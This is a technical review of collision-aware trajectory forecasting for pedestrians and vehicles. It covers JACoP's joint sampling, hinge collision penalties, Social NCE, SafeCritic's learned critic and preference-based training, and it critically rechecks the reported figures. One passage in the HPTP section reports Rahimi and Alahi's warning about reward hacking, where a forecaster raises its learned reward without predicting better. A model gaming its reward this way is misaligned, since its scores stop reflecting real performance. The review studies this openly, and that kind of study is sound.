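JACoP, by Liu and colleagues, avoids most repairs by choosing compatible paths from the start. It builds on JFP's pairwise energies and works in six steps.

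1. It compresses the recorded future paths in the training data to four numbers each, groups similar ones, and keeps the centre of each group as an *anchor*, a typical way of moving.
2. For each person, a network scores the anchors. It uses the person's past movement, the neighbours' positions and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 360 directions.
3. The method removes anchors that run into obstacles and keeps the 20 with the highest scores. Another network then adapts these to the individual.
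4. A third network scores how well each candidate for one person fits with each candidate for a neighbour. It learns this from the pair of candidates closest to the two recorded paths.
5. The method masks every pair of candidates that collide, by giving it a large negative score.
6. It draws complete scenes by *Gibbs sampling*. Everyone starts with a path drawn from their own candidates, and the method then repeatedly redraws each person's path given everybody else's.

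In JACoP, high scores mean a good fit, so the probability of a path $Y_i$ in the last step is

$$P(Y_i\mid Y_{j\neq i})\propto\exp\Big(E_i(Y_i)+\sum_{j}E_{ij}(Y_i,Y_j)\Big).$$

If Ben is on the north side, the mask makes the northern path almost impossible for Ana, so she goes south. But the published algorithm redraws each person's path against the others' paths from the previous round. If it is followed literally and Ana and Ben both start on the north side, they both move south, then both north again, and never get past each other. JACoP's low collision rate suggests that the code uses the latest paths instead, as standard Gibbs sampling does.

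The training losses contain no collision term. They measure only how well the anchors, adapted paths and chosen pairs match the recordings. Removing parts of the method in an ablation shows which parts produce the improvement. The figures are averages over the five ETH/UCY scenes.

| Version | Infeasible paths | Collision rate | Joint ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters, no joint sampling | 8.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 m |
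| With obstacle filter | 3.2% | 11.5% | 0.49 m |
| With obstacle filter and collision mask | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.46 m |
| Full method, with Gibbs sampling | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.46 m |

The obstacle filter removes almost two thirds of the infeasible paths. Some remain, perhaps because the network adapts the anchors after the filter has checked them. The collision mask has no effect unless the method uses Gibbs sampling to sample whole scenes. Without it, the mask changes only the ranking of each person's own candidates. The method then combines everyone's top-ranked candidates into one scene, everyone's second-ranked candidates into another, and so on, and people in these scenes can still collide.

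Gibbs sampling reduces the collision rate from 12% to 0.2%, while the average joint ADE improves by only two millimetres. Predictions with nearly the same joint error can therefore have very different collision rates. In the crowded UNIV scene, the full method's collision rate is 0.6%, below the 3.5% in the recordings.

The ablation does not include a version with Gibbs sampling and the learned scores but no mask, so there is no way to tell how many collisions the learned scores would have prevented by themselves. The evaluation may also make the result look better than it is, because Liu and colleagues check for collisions only at the frames. If the mask does the same, both checks miss the same collisions between frames.

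JACoP trades best-case accuracy for a low collision rate. Its best-of-20 ADE is high, and its joint ADE of 0.46 m is higher than those of the four older forecasters, although its average error over all 20 samples is the lowest, at 0.68 m. Sampling also takes time because each round has to redraw everyone in the scene. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for simulation and crowd analysis, where speed matters less than in a vehicle.

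The selection step also works with other forecasters. Liu and colleagues applied it, with the obstacle filter, to AgentFormer's predictions and describe no retraining of AgentFormer. The collision rate fell from 7.6% to 0.4% and the infeasible share from 12.2% to 0.5%. But ADE rose from 0.23 m to 0.34 m, and in UNIV from 0.25 m to 0.62 m. AgentFormer doesn't use a map, so the obstacle filter rejected most of its candidates, and the selector had to choose from the remaining ones, which were often inaccurate.

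### Where the collision rule sits

These methods reduce collisions without a safety objective in the narrow sense, which is a training term that scores generated futures for collisions or infeasibility. But some of them use a collision rule outside the loss, so those methods aren't evidence that recorded paths alone are enough to reduce collisions.

| Method | Collision rule | Change in collisions |
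|---|---|---|
| Joint loss, AgentFormer | None | 6.3% to 5.4% of people |
| Joint loss, View Vertically | None | 7.7% to 8.8% of people |
| JFP with MultiPath++, two road users | None | 6.4% to 3.0% of scenes |
| SGANv2 refinement, ETH/UCY | Selects the paths to repair | 4.1% to 2.8% of primary pedestrians |
| JACoP, mask and Gibbs sampling | Excludes colliding pairs | 11.5% to 0.2% of people |

The rows use different measures, so only the change within each row is meaningful. NMRF, CODA and braid prediction are also methods without a rule. SGANv2's refinement is a mixed case because a rule selects the paths and a learned network moves them. JACoP's mask checks generated paths for collisions at prediction time, regardless of what the recording shows, just as a safety objective does in training.

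An avoidance rule can also be built into the network's structure. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics* (2022) combines neural networks with an explicit physical model of walking, in the tradition of Social Force. In tests with 50 to 200 people per scene, the combined model had a lower collision rate than two purely neural forecasters at every density, though its rate rose with the number of people. This result supports building avoidance into the model, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn avoidance from recordings alone.

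Luo and colleagues compared a learned preference with a hand-written rule by replacing JFP's learned energies with a mask that gives overlapping pairs an energy of a billion and all other pairs zero. Applied to a trained forecaster, the mask lowered overlaps from 0.99 to 0.75 per scene, slightly better than the 0.79 achieved with the learned energies. But the joint ADE for pairs of nearby road users was higher with the mask, at 0.45 m compared with 0.36 m for the learned energies. The mask rules out two cars occupying the same space, but it doesn't encode which of them is likely to give way. When the researchers retrained the whole model with the mask in place, the results were worse on every measure, with 1.16 overlaps per scene.

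Learned energies removed almost as many overlaps as the mask, an explicit rule, and predicted the interactions better. This is good evidence that collisions can be reduced without a safety objective, at least in traffic. But an explicit rule doesn't always work either, since the mask left three quarters of the overlaps in place. Some scenes may have had no compatible combination among the candidates, and in others the approximate search may have missed one.

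For pedestrians, the evidence favours combining the two. Joint training and better interaction models make forecasts more realistic, but in UNIV collision rates have remained far above the recorded ones. A rule applied to the finished forecast can remove most of the remaining collisions, and its threshold can be changed without retraining. However, it adds computation to every forecast and can't supply a good path that the forecaster never generated. A collision penalty in the loss would influence which paths the forecaster generates.

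## Can a collision penalty simply be added to the loss?

Researchers can add a collision penalty to the loss with a few lines of code, and several have reduced collisions this way with little or no drop in accuracy. Its effect depends on the shape of the penalty and its weight relative to the displacement error. Most of the evidence on pedestrians comes from models that predict a single path per person, or a single step at a time, so it is weaker evidence about forecasters that generate 20 futures.

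### A penalty with a slope

A plain collision count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The usual substitute is a *hinge*, which is zero while two generated people keep their distance and rises steadily once they come closer than $r$:

$$h(d)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d}{r}\Big).$$

Suppose Ana and Ben are $d=0.1$ m apart and $r=0.2$ m. The penalty is 0.5, and its slope is $-1/r=-5$ per metre. If each of them moves a centimetre outwards, the distance grows to 0.12 m and the penalty falls to 0.4. In terms of Ana's position $y_A$ and Ben's position $y_B$, the gradient is

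$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial y_A}=-\frac{1}{r}\,\frac{y_A-y_B}{d},$$

so a training step pushes Ana directly away from Ben, and Ben directly away from Ana.

The hinge gives no useful direction in two cases. If the two positions coincide, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and no direction is better than any other. When the positions are more than $r$ apart, the slope is zero. This is right for people on opposite sides of a public square, but the slope is also zero for two people 0.21 m apart who are about to collide.

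Even when two people are within $r$ of each other, the penalty can push them in an unhelpful direction. When they walk head-on, the line between them is also their line of travel, so the penalty makes them speed up or slow down instead of stepping aside. With frames 0.4 seconds apart, a small change in timing can move the overlap between two frames, where the penalty doesn't apply. Replacing $d$ with the smallest distance during each step largely solves this. If two people pass each other in straight lines, the line between them at their closest point is at right angles to their relative motion, so the penalty pushes them sideways unless they are exactly in line.

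### Looking further ahead

*Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (Liang and Lee, 2026) presents a penalty that acts sideways and several seconds early. In laboratory recordings from Jülich of 30 encounters between two people, Liang and Lee found that people typically accelerate sideways early on. Their model, CPGAN, is a GAN that predicts each person's velocity one step ahead and repeats this to simulate a crowd.

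For each person $i$ and each oncoming neighbour $j$, the loss assumes that $i$ keeps their forward speed and predicted sideways acceleration, while $j$ keeps walking at their current velocity. It then finds the smallest distance $d_{\min}$ between them over the next five seconds and adds

$$\mathcal L_{\text{col}}=\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\;0.4\ \mathrm{m}-d_{\min}^{(i,j)}\big).$$

The sideways velocity is the only part of this formula that the network predicts, so the gradient can only change sideways motion. For people walking in the same direction, the loss uses a simpler hinge on the distance at the next step.

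| Version | Collisions, opposite directions | Collisions, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 9.87% | 16.27% |
| Look-ahead penalty only | 0.43% | 9.56% |
| Both penalties | 0.36% | 6.13% |
| Real people in the experiment | 0.34% | 0.93% |

The look-ahead penalty reduces collisions between oncoming people almost to the real rate. The simulated people leave the corridor about as fast as the real ones, so they don't avoid collisions by stopping. Collisions between people walking in the same direction remain more than six times as common as in reality, perhaps because the next-step hinge acts only when two people are about to overlap. The training and test data both come from one series of corridor experiments, and such orderly two-way traffic is easier to learn than movement in a public square.

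CPGAN trains on recorded scenes in which it generates only one person's next velocity. A penalty can therefore reduce collisions between generated people even if the neighbours in training are recorded. This probably works because the model predicts only one step ahead, and over such a short time a neighbour's generated position would hardly differ from the recorded one. Over a 4.8-second forecast, the two positions can be far apart.

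### Adapting the penalty to the crowd

Korbmacher and Tordeux (2024), in *Toward Better Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, added a time-to-collision penalty to Social LSTM. They trained and tested the model on people they had filmed at Lyon's Festival of Lights, at densities of 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre, and found that the best weight for the penalty depended on the density.

*Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* uses the same recordings and attributes part of the difficulty to the fixed body radius of 0.2 m. Its own loss is a hinge with an adjustable radius $\bar R$:

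$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{ADE}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d_{ij,t}}{2\bar R}\Big).$$

$\bar R$ is half the average distance between all pairs of people less than 0.4 m apart, calculated at each step and then averaged over the forecast. In one example scene, $\bar R$ is 0.163 m, so the penalty starts when two people's centres are 0.326 m apart instead of 0.4 m.

The penalty uses the neighbours' predicted positions, according to the printed formula, which marks both positions in $d_{ij,t}$ as predictions. The positions used for the radius lack that mark, so they seem to come from the recordings. That would be sensible, since a radius based on predictions would shrink if the forecaster placed people closer together. The code is available only on request.

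Because the radius is an average, the loss still penalises some recorded behaviour. If one pair walked 0.26 m apart and another 0.34 m, the radius would be 0.30 m, and the loss would penalise a forecaster for the closer pair even if it reproduced both perfectly.

The table compares Social LSTM without a penalty, with the occupancy penalty and with the earlier time-to-collision penalty. Two pedestrians count as colliding when their centres come within 0.4 m of each other.

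| Crowd density | ADE, no penalty | ADE, occupancy | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, occupancy | Collisions, time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.499 m | 0.463 m | 40.6% | 22.9% | 37.5% |
| Medium | 0.345 m | 0.323 m | 29.2% | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| High | 0.241 m | 0.239 m | 33.8% | 25.5% | 19.3% |
| Very high | 0.259 m | 0.238 m | 51.3% | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| Mixed | 0.257 m | 0.248 m | 39.3% | 29.9% | 26.1% |

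The paper's abstract says collisions fell by "up to" 31%, but 31% is close to the average of the five relative reductions, which range from 8% to 58%. ADE fell by about 5% on average. The time-to-collision penalty prevented more collisions in the high, very high and mixed sets, but raised ADE there by 4% to 23%. Liang and Lee also found that it failed to prevent collisions between people walking in opposite directions.

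The occupancy penalty is least effective in the densest crowd, partly because people between $2\bar R$ and 0.4 m apart count as colliding in the evaluation but incur no penalty in training. Many recorded people also come within 0.4 m of each other, so without their collision rate it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 47% is the forecaster's error.

### Keeping people off unwalkable ground

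A penalty for walking into obstacles requires a map. In *SceneAware* (Bai and Shim, 2025), a language model that accepts images turns one picture of each scene into a mask $M$, with 1 for walkable ground and 0 for everything else. Training then adds

$$\mathcal L_C=\lambda_C\sum_{t}C(\hat y_t,M),\qquad \lambda_C=30,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the predicted position $\hat y_t$ is on unwalkable ground or outside the picture, and 0 otherwise. A path with three steps inside a building therefore adds 90 to the loss. As printed, however, this is a plain count with a gradient of zero, so a larger weight wouldn't help. The penalty can affect training only if the code uses a smoother version of $C$.

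Bai and Shim don't compare the model with and without the penalty, and they don't count infeasible paths. Their closest ablation replaces the mask with the raw picture. With the mask, the average ADE is 0.063 m for a single prediction and 0.061 m for the best of 20, compared with 0.070 m and 0.068 m with the picture. Both differences are about 10%, although the paper's text gives 31%. The raw-picture version doesn't produce a mask, so it presumably has no penalty either, in which case the comparison changes two things at once.

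SceneAware's errors are also suspiciously low. The best earlier single-path forecaster in the same comparison has an ADE of 0.29 m, more than four times as high, and drawing 20 samples instead of one hardly improves SceneAware's result. People's movements over 4.8 seconds are not that predictable, so the evaluation probably differs from the usual one. SceneAware therefore provides no good evidence that its penalty works.

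A hinge can solve the gradient problem for obstacles too. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, use the signed distance $\phi$ to the edge of the drivable area, which is negative inside the area and positive outside it. With $K$ predicted futures and a safety margin $m$, their penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{off}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\;\phi(y^{(k)}_t)+m\big).$$

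Without a margin, a position 2 m off the road adds 2 to the sum, and moving it 10 cm towards the road reduces this to 1.9. The penalty covers all six predicted futures, including those that a best-of-K loss would leave uncorrected. It reduced the forecaster Wayformer's off-road score from 2.73 to 1.58 on one driving dataset and from 0.68 to 0.28 on another, while the best-of-six ADE changed by at most a centimetre. Some improvement in the score was to be expected, because it measures the same kind of deviation as the penalty, but the almost unchanged accuracy is encouraging.

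The same formula would work for pedestrians if a map of walkable ground were available. Thin walls would still be a problem because the nearest walkable point may be on the far side, and the penalty would then push the path through the wall.

### Learning from artificial collisions

*Social NCE* argues that penalties on predicted positions stop working late in training, because the predicted paths then resemble the recorded ones, which rarely collide, leaving little to penalise. This is a reasonable objection for a model that predicts one path per person. It applies less to a model that predicts 20 futures, because most of them never match the recording and can still contain collisions.

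The paper's alternative is to create artificial examples of bad positions and train the network to recognise them:

1. An encoder summarises a person's observed past and surroundings as a vector $q$.
2. The person's recorded position up to four steps ahead, with a little noise, becomes the positive example.
3. Eight points on a circle of radius 0.2 m around each neighbour's recorded position at that time become negative examples, also with a little noise.
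4. A second network turns each of these positions into a vector, $k_0$ for the positive example and $k_1,\dots,k_N$ for the negative ones.
5. Training makes $q$ more similar to $k_0$ than to the others.

For a single future step, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}=-\ln\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_0/\tau)}{\sum_{n=0}^{N}\exp(q\cdot k_n/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

One neighbour gives eight negative examples. If all nine positions are equally similar to $q$, the loss is $\ln 9$, or 2.2. If the similarity is 0.5 higher for the true position than for the others, the loss falls to 0.05. The training loss is the forecaster's usual loss plus this term multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

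Social NCE changes the summary that the forecaster uses to generate paths, but it never measures the distance between two generated people. It therefore isn't a safety objective in the strict sense, and it can't coordinate choices that the past doesn't reveal. In the corridor example, Ana goes north in half of the recordings and south in the other half after the same past, so the south side is a positive example for her as often as a negative one.

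| Forecaster and benchmark | Collisions without Social NCE | Collisions with Social NCE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN, ETH/UCY | 4.70% | 2.96% | 37% |
| Trajectron++, ETH/UCY | 1.37% | 0.93% | 32% |
| Social LSTM, TrajNet++ | 6.44% | 5.31% | 18% |
| Directional LSTM, TrajNet++ | 5.49% | 4.59% | 16% |

Final displacement errors changed by about 1% or less. The paper reports a larger reduction for Trajectron++, 45.7%, because it averages the percentage reductions in the five scenes. The collision rate fell by 100% in the sparse ETH scene, from 1.16% to zero, but by only 9% in the crowded UNIV scene. The reductions on TrajNet++ are about half as large as those on ETH/UCY.

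The effect of Social NCE depends heavily on where the negative examples are placed. In a simulation with a robot and five pedestrians, Social NCE reduced the robot's collision rate from 11.1% to 3.4%, but placing the negative examples at random positions raised it to 18.6%. Using examples from only the next step left the rate almost unchanged, probably because a collision one step away is too late to avoid.

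Sen, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility Report*, retrained the two ETH/UCY forecasters with the original code and also rewrote it in another software framework. They report 35.7% fewer collisions for Trajectron++ and 35.1% fewer for Social-STGCNN, with final errors changing by less than 1%. The collision figures appear to compare the rewritten code with the original paper's baselines. Against the same baselines, the original code reduces collisions by about 31% and 36%. The reported change in final error matches the original code's results, but the rewritten Trajectron++ has a final error about 6% higher than the baseline. Both versions still support the claim that Social NCE reduces collisions.

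### When "safety-oriented" means fewer large errors

Some losses with "safety" in their name contain no collision term at all. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, start from the idea that a few very wrong forecasts matter more to safety than many slightly wrong ones. For an error $e$ in either coordinate, their loss is

$$\ell(e)=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le 1\ \mathrm m,\\ 1.2\,e^2 & \text{if } |e|>1\ \mathrm m.\end{cases}$$

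An error of 0.9 m gives a loss of 0.81, as with ordinary squared error, but an error of 1.1 m gives 1.45 instead of 1.21. The loss was tested on one intersection in Aachen, Germany, with 59,095 test samples and forecasts of 2.4 seconds.

| Model | ADE | FDE | Samples with ADE over 1 m | Samples with FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Weighted loss | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
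| Weighted loss, with traffic and crossing data | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

With the weighted loss alone, the number of samples above the limit fell by 34.8% for ADE and by 19.8% for FDE. These samples overlap heavily because a new one starts every 0.2 seconds, so a few badly predicted walks may account for many of the 247 cases. The model in the last row also takes the time to collision with nearby vehicles and the location of crossings as inputs, but the loss still compares its output only with the recorded path.

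Such a loss can miss a head-on collision. In the corridor example, predicting that both Ana and Ben go south gives errors of 0.8 m and zero, so neither gets extra weight. Avineri and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of a lower crash risk, and that the 1 m limit is their own choice rather than an established safety boundary.

### Choosing the weight

A collision penalty competes with the displacement error, so its weight determines how far the forecaster may depart from the recordings to avoid a collision. Suppose two friends were recorded walking 0.3 m apart, and the hinge starts at $r=0.4$ m. If the loss adds up both friends' distance errors and the penalty, moving each friend outwards by $x$ changes it by

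$$2x-\lambda\,\frac{2x}{r}$$

until they are 0.4 m apart. With $\lambda$ below 0.4 m, the recorded positions have the lowest loss. With $\lambda$ above 0.4 m, the lowest loss comes from separating the friends to exactly 0.4 m. A slight increase in weight can therefore change how every close group walks. Squared errors make the change gradual, but then any positive weight moves the friends at least a little.

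Tests of the occupancy loss show this trade-off on real data. A fixed radius of 0.2 m reduced collisions by 14 to 23 percentage points in the mixed, high and very high density sets, compared with 4 to 9 points for the adjustable radius. But the fixed radius raised displacement errors in all three sets, while the adjustable one lowered them. Each weight was also chosen to reduce collisions without raising ADE or FDE, which partly explains why the main results show no trade-off.

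Their best weights were 0.01 for low and medium density, 0.001 for high density and 0.002 for very high density. Part of this variation may come from the way the formula adds things up. It averages the displacement error over people and steps but sums the penalty. For $N$ people and 12 steps, the displacement error pulls on each position with a strength of $1/(12N)$, while an overlapping neighbour pushes with a strength of $\lambda/\bar R$. The two balance at

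$$\lambda=\frac{\bar R}{12N},$$

which for $\bar R=0.2$ m is 0.0033 with five people and 0.0008 with 20. If the code follows the printed formula, the same weight thus becomes stronger as the scene gets more crowded. Averaging the penalty as well would remove that effect. Such details also make weights from different papers impossible to compare, so SceneAware's 30 need not be a stronger penalty than 0.01.

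The weight can also change over the course of a forecast. *TrafficSim* (2021), a simulator for road traffic, uses

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big[\lambda(t)\,\mathcal L^t_{\text{imitation}}+\big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal L^t_{\text{collision}}\Big]$$

and lowers $\lambda(t)$ as the simulation proceeds. Early on, the simulated scene is close to the recorded one, which is then a good guide. Once the simulated road users have made different choices, the recording says less about what they should do next, and collision avoidance gets more weight.

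With a best-of-20 loss, the displacement error corrects only the most accurate scene at each training step. If the penalty covers all 20 scenes, no accuracy term counters it in the other 19. Even a small weight can then separate Ana and Ben, but it can also distort their paths, and direct optimisation of a preference cost has produced degenerate ones. The simple hinge has a milder failure, because it stops acting at $r$. With $r=0.2$ m, Ana and Ben could end up passing exactly 0.2 m apart, although their recorded distance was 0.8 m. A collision rate with the same threshold would be zero, so an evaluation should also report the rate at larger distances.

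## How do critics, rewards and preference rankings train a forecaster for safety?

A collision penalty in the loss works only if its formula has a useful slope, but *reinforcement learning* doesn't require one. The forecaster generates futures, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes futures with high rewards more likely. The reward can be as simple as a yes-or-no collision check.

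Forecasters trained with critics, rewards or rankings mostly predict a quarter to a half fewer collisions than the models they were compared with, usually with little loss of accuracy. It is less certain how much of the reduction comes from the safety score, because most of the experiments also changed other things.

### Learning from a yes-or-no check

REINFORCE, the simplest method, estimates how the expected reward $R$ changes with the network's weights $\theta$:

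$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\big[R(Y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(Y)\big].$$

Policy-gradient training samples futures $Y$ from the forecaster and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to its reward $R$. This requires the probability $p_\theta(Y)$ of each future, but $R$ need not be differentiable.

The gradient estimates are noisy, especially when collisions are rare. Suppose the forecaster puts Ana and Ben on the same side of the corridor with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Each collision contributes $-(1-p)$ to the estimate, and each safe scene contributes 0. The expected value is the true gradient, $-p(1-p)$. At $p=1\%$, on average 99 scenes in 100 contribute 0 and the other contributes −0.99, so the true gradient is about −0.01. The standard deviation for a single scene is about ten times the size of the gradient,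 so it takes about 100 scenes to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

### SafeCritic's learned collision check

Van der Heiden and colleagues avoided these estimates by training a second network to predict the result of the collision check. SafeCritic has four parts:

1. The *generator* reads everyone's past path, adds random noise and generates the next positions step by step. For each person, it also receives a grid that marks nearby people and obstacles.
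2. The *discriminator* learns to distinguish generated paths from recorded ones, as in Social GAN.
3. The *collision checker* is an ordinary program with no trainable weights, which tests the generated positions for contact.
4. The *critic* is a recurrent network that receives the generated path up to step $t$, along with the grid, and predicts the checker's result for step $t+1$.

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction $V_\psi$ and the checker's result $R$:

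$$\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(V_\psi(\hat Y_{\le t})-R(\hat Y_{t+1})\big)^2\Big].$$

The generator then learns through the critic by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial V_\psi}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial V_\psi}{\partial\hat Y}\,\frac{\partial\hat Y}{\partial\theta}.$$

The checker's flat output doesn't matter because the checker doesn't appear in this gradient. The critic's output has a slope because the critic predicts one step ahead, and the risk of a collision in the next step rises gradually as two people approach each other. If the critic puts Ana's risk at 0.7 where she is and 0.5 ten centimetres further north, training moves her predicted path north.

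The critic's accuracy limits how safe the generator can be. If the critic underestimates the risk in some situation, training can move paths into it until the critic learns from the resulting collisions. The generator also trains on the discriminator's score and a best-of-K squared error, which keep its paths realistic. Van der Heiden and colleagues conclude that a weighted combination of "safe" and "real" gives a perfect balance, but they don't publish the weights or a comparison of different ones.

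The table shows collisions between people in three UCY recordings. The paper gives no unit for these figures.

| Forecaster | Students3 (campus) | Zara1 | Zara2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCritic | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| SoPhie | 0.62 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Social GAN | 0.55 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 1.43 |
| Linear model | 1.24 | 3.77 | 3.63 | 2.88 |
| Recorded paths | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

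On average, the linear model has 4.6 times as many collisions as SafeCritic, Social GAN has 2.3 times as many, and SoPhie, a GAN that also uses images of the scene, has 1.7 times as many. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that SafeCritic produces three times fewer collisions than each of these models in all settings, but the averages support this only for the linear model. Nearly two thirds of the improvement over Social GAN comes from the Zara1 recording. In the crowded Students3 recording, SafeCritic has only 13% fewer collisions than Social GAN.

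SafeCritic was also the most accurate model in the comparison. Its average ADE on UCY was 0.37 m, compared with 0.41 m for SoPhie and 0.51 m for Social GAN. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, its ADE was 14.4 pixels and SoPhie's was 16.3.

Without its critic, SafeCritic had an ADE of 0.39 m on UCY and 15.1 pixels on the Stanford data. Adding the critic improved accuracy by about 5%, but the paper gives no collision figures for the version without it. SafeCritic had fewer collisions than Social GAN, but this can't be attributed to the critic alone because the two models also represent neighbours and obstacles differently. The critic also trains the forecaster to avoid obstacles, though the paper doesn't report how many predicted paths still run into them.

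### Learning from human preferences

Choosing the better of two forecasts is often easier than scoring either one. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *HPTP*, applied such comparisons to vehicle forecasts. They collected about 1,500 driving scenes in which even the best prediction from at least one of two forecasters ended more than five metres from the recorded end point. Annotators saw ten predicted paths from each forecaster and chose the set that was more diverse and followed the driving rules. Each choice took about 20 seconds.

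A *reward model* then learned to give the preferred set a higher score. If the scores are $r_w$ for the preferred set and $r_l$ for the other, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The best version of the reward model agreed with the annotators in 80% of cases. Because the reward model is a neural network, its gradient can train the forecaster directly, as the critic's gradient does in SafeCritic.

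The gains were small. On the full validation set, the average distance by which paths left the drivable area fell from 0.26 to 0.25, and the best-of-ten ADE from 1.029 to 1.025. On the hardest scenes, the off-road distance fell by 5% and the ADE by 3%. The reward model also takes displacement errors as inputs, so its score partly measures closeness to the recorded path.

Rahimi and Alahi warn of *reward hacking*, in which a forecaster learns to raise its reward without predicting better. A reward model is reliable only for paths similar to those the annotators saw, and training can push the forecaster towards unfamiliar paths that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The usual remedy is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new predictions have moved from the original ones. Rahimi and Alahi say they add this penalty, but the loss printed with their results contains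 only the reward.

### Ranking futures automatically

Azevedo and colleagues replaced the annotators with a formula and did without a reward model. They describe their work as the first to apply preference optimisation to trajectory prediction. That is true at most of this direct form, since Rahimi and Alahi had already trained a forecaster on human preferences. The method starts from a trained vehicle forecaster that gives a probability for each predicted path:

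1. It combines everyone's most probable paths into one scene, everyone's second most probable paths into another, and so on.
2. It calculates a cost for each scene from the final displacement error and any overlaps between road users.
3. It ranks the scenes by cost.
4. It trains the forecaster to give higher-ranked scenes more probability than lower-ranked ones.

The cost of scene $k$ is

$$C_k=\mathrm{avgFDE}_k+\lambda R_k .$$

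Here avgFDE is the average final error of everyone in the scene. For any two road users at a distance $d$ below a limit $r$, the overlap is $1-d/r$, and $R_k$ is the average of these overlaps. Because $R_k$ is an average, adding a mild collision to a severe one can lower it. For example, a single overlap of 0.8 gives $R_k=0.8$, but adding a second overlap of 0.2 reduces $R_k$ to 0.5.

The weight $\lambda$ is 1,000, so scenes with collisions generally rank last. Suppose that in the corridor recording, Ana is on the north side and Ben is on the south, and a collision has an average overlap of 0.5.

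| Generated scene | avgFDE | Cost with $\lambda=0$ | Cost with $\lambda=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana north, Ben south | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| Ana south, Ben north | 0.8 m | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both north | 0.4 m | 0.4 | 500.4 |

The collision term moves the colliding prediction to last place in the ranking. Without the term, that prediction ranks above the safe alternative, as it does with a loss on recorded paths.

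The training loss comes from *SimPO* (Simple Preference Optimization), a method for language models. For a better scene with probability $\pi_w$ and a worse one with probability $\pi_l$, it is

$$\mathcal L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\ln\pi_w-\beta\ln\pi_l-\gamma\big).$$

For QCNet, one of the forecasters, $\beta=2$ and the margin $\gamma=5$. The loss is 5.8 if the better scene has a probability of 40% and the worse one 60%, and it falls to 0.3 if the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The better scene must be $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely as the worse one to meet the margin. For more than two scenes, Azevedo and colleagues use the whole ranking and set a larger margin for scenes that are further apart in it.

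This loss can make a forecaster overconfident about safe alternatives. Suppose Ana takes the north side in 70% of recordings and the south side in 30%, with Ben always on the other side. The recorded arrangement always ranks first, so each arrangement is preferred as often as it was recorded. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=5$, the two-scene loss is lowest when the forecaster gives the arrangements probabilities of about 93% and 7%, whereas an even split in the recordings would lead to equal probabilities.

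The researchers trained for five passes over about 15% of the original training scenes, choosing those that contained a predicted collision or in which the costs differed clearly. The table gives the final error of the best of six joint futures and the scene collision rate per thousand predicted futures, where a collision means coming within a metre. The percentages are recalculated from the published values.

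| Forecaster | Dataset | Collisions before | Collisions after | Final error before | Final error after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 8.64 | 6.29 | 1.366 m | 1.375 m | +1% |
| FJMP, marginal | Argoverse 2 | 28.43 | 26.52 | 2.128 m | 2.199 m | +3% |
| FJMP, joint | Argoverse 2 | 25.34 | 25.20 | 2.013 m | 2.020 m | +0.3% |
| FJMP, marginal | Interaction | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.616 m | 0.617 m | +0.2% |
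| FJMP, joint | Interaction | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.633 m | 0.745 m | +18% |
| BeTop | Waymo | 12.81 | 8.14 | 4.153 m | 4.453 m | +7% |

Collisions fell by 27% for QCNet and by 36% for BeTop. The paper reports a 9% increase in error for the marginal version of FJMP on Argoverse 2, but the increase calculated from its own figures is 3%. The worst trade-off was on the Interaction dataset, where the joint version of FJMP became 18% less accurate to remove collisions that already occurred in only one in 10,000 futures.

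The improvement is larger when each future is weighted by its probability. QCNet's weighted collision rate fell by 57%, from 2.86 to 1.23 per thousand. The method works largely by redistributing probability, which also changes which paths share a scene, so it needs varied futures to choose from. Azevedo and colleagues attribute FJMP's smaller gains to its futures, which were often nearly identical. When they had QCNet generate 15 joint futures and kept the six most probable after training, the unweighted collision rate fell by 64%.

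The results also depend on the margin $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$, QCNet's collision rate more than tripled to 28.75 per thousand, and its final error rose by 27%. With $\gamma=10$, the collision rate fell to 5.41, but the final error rose by 6%.

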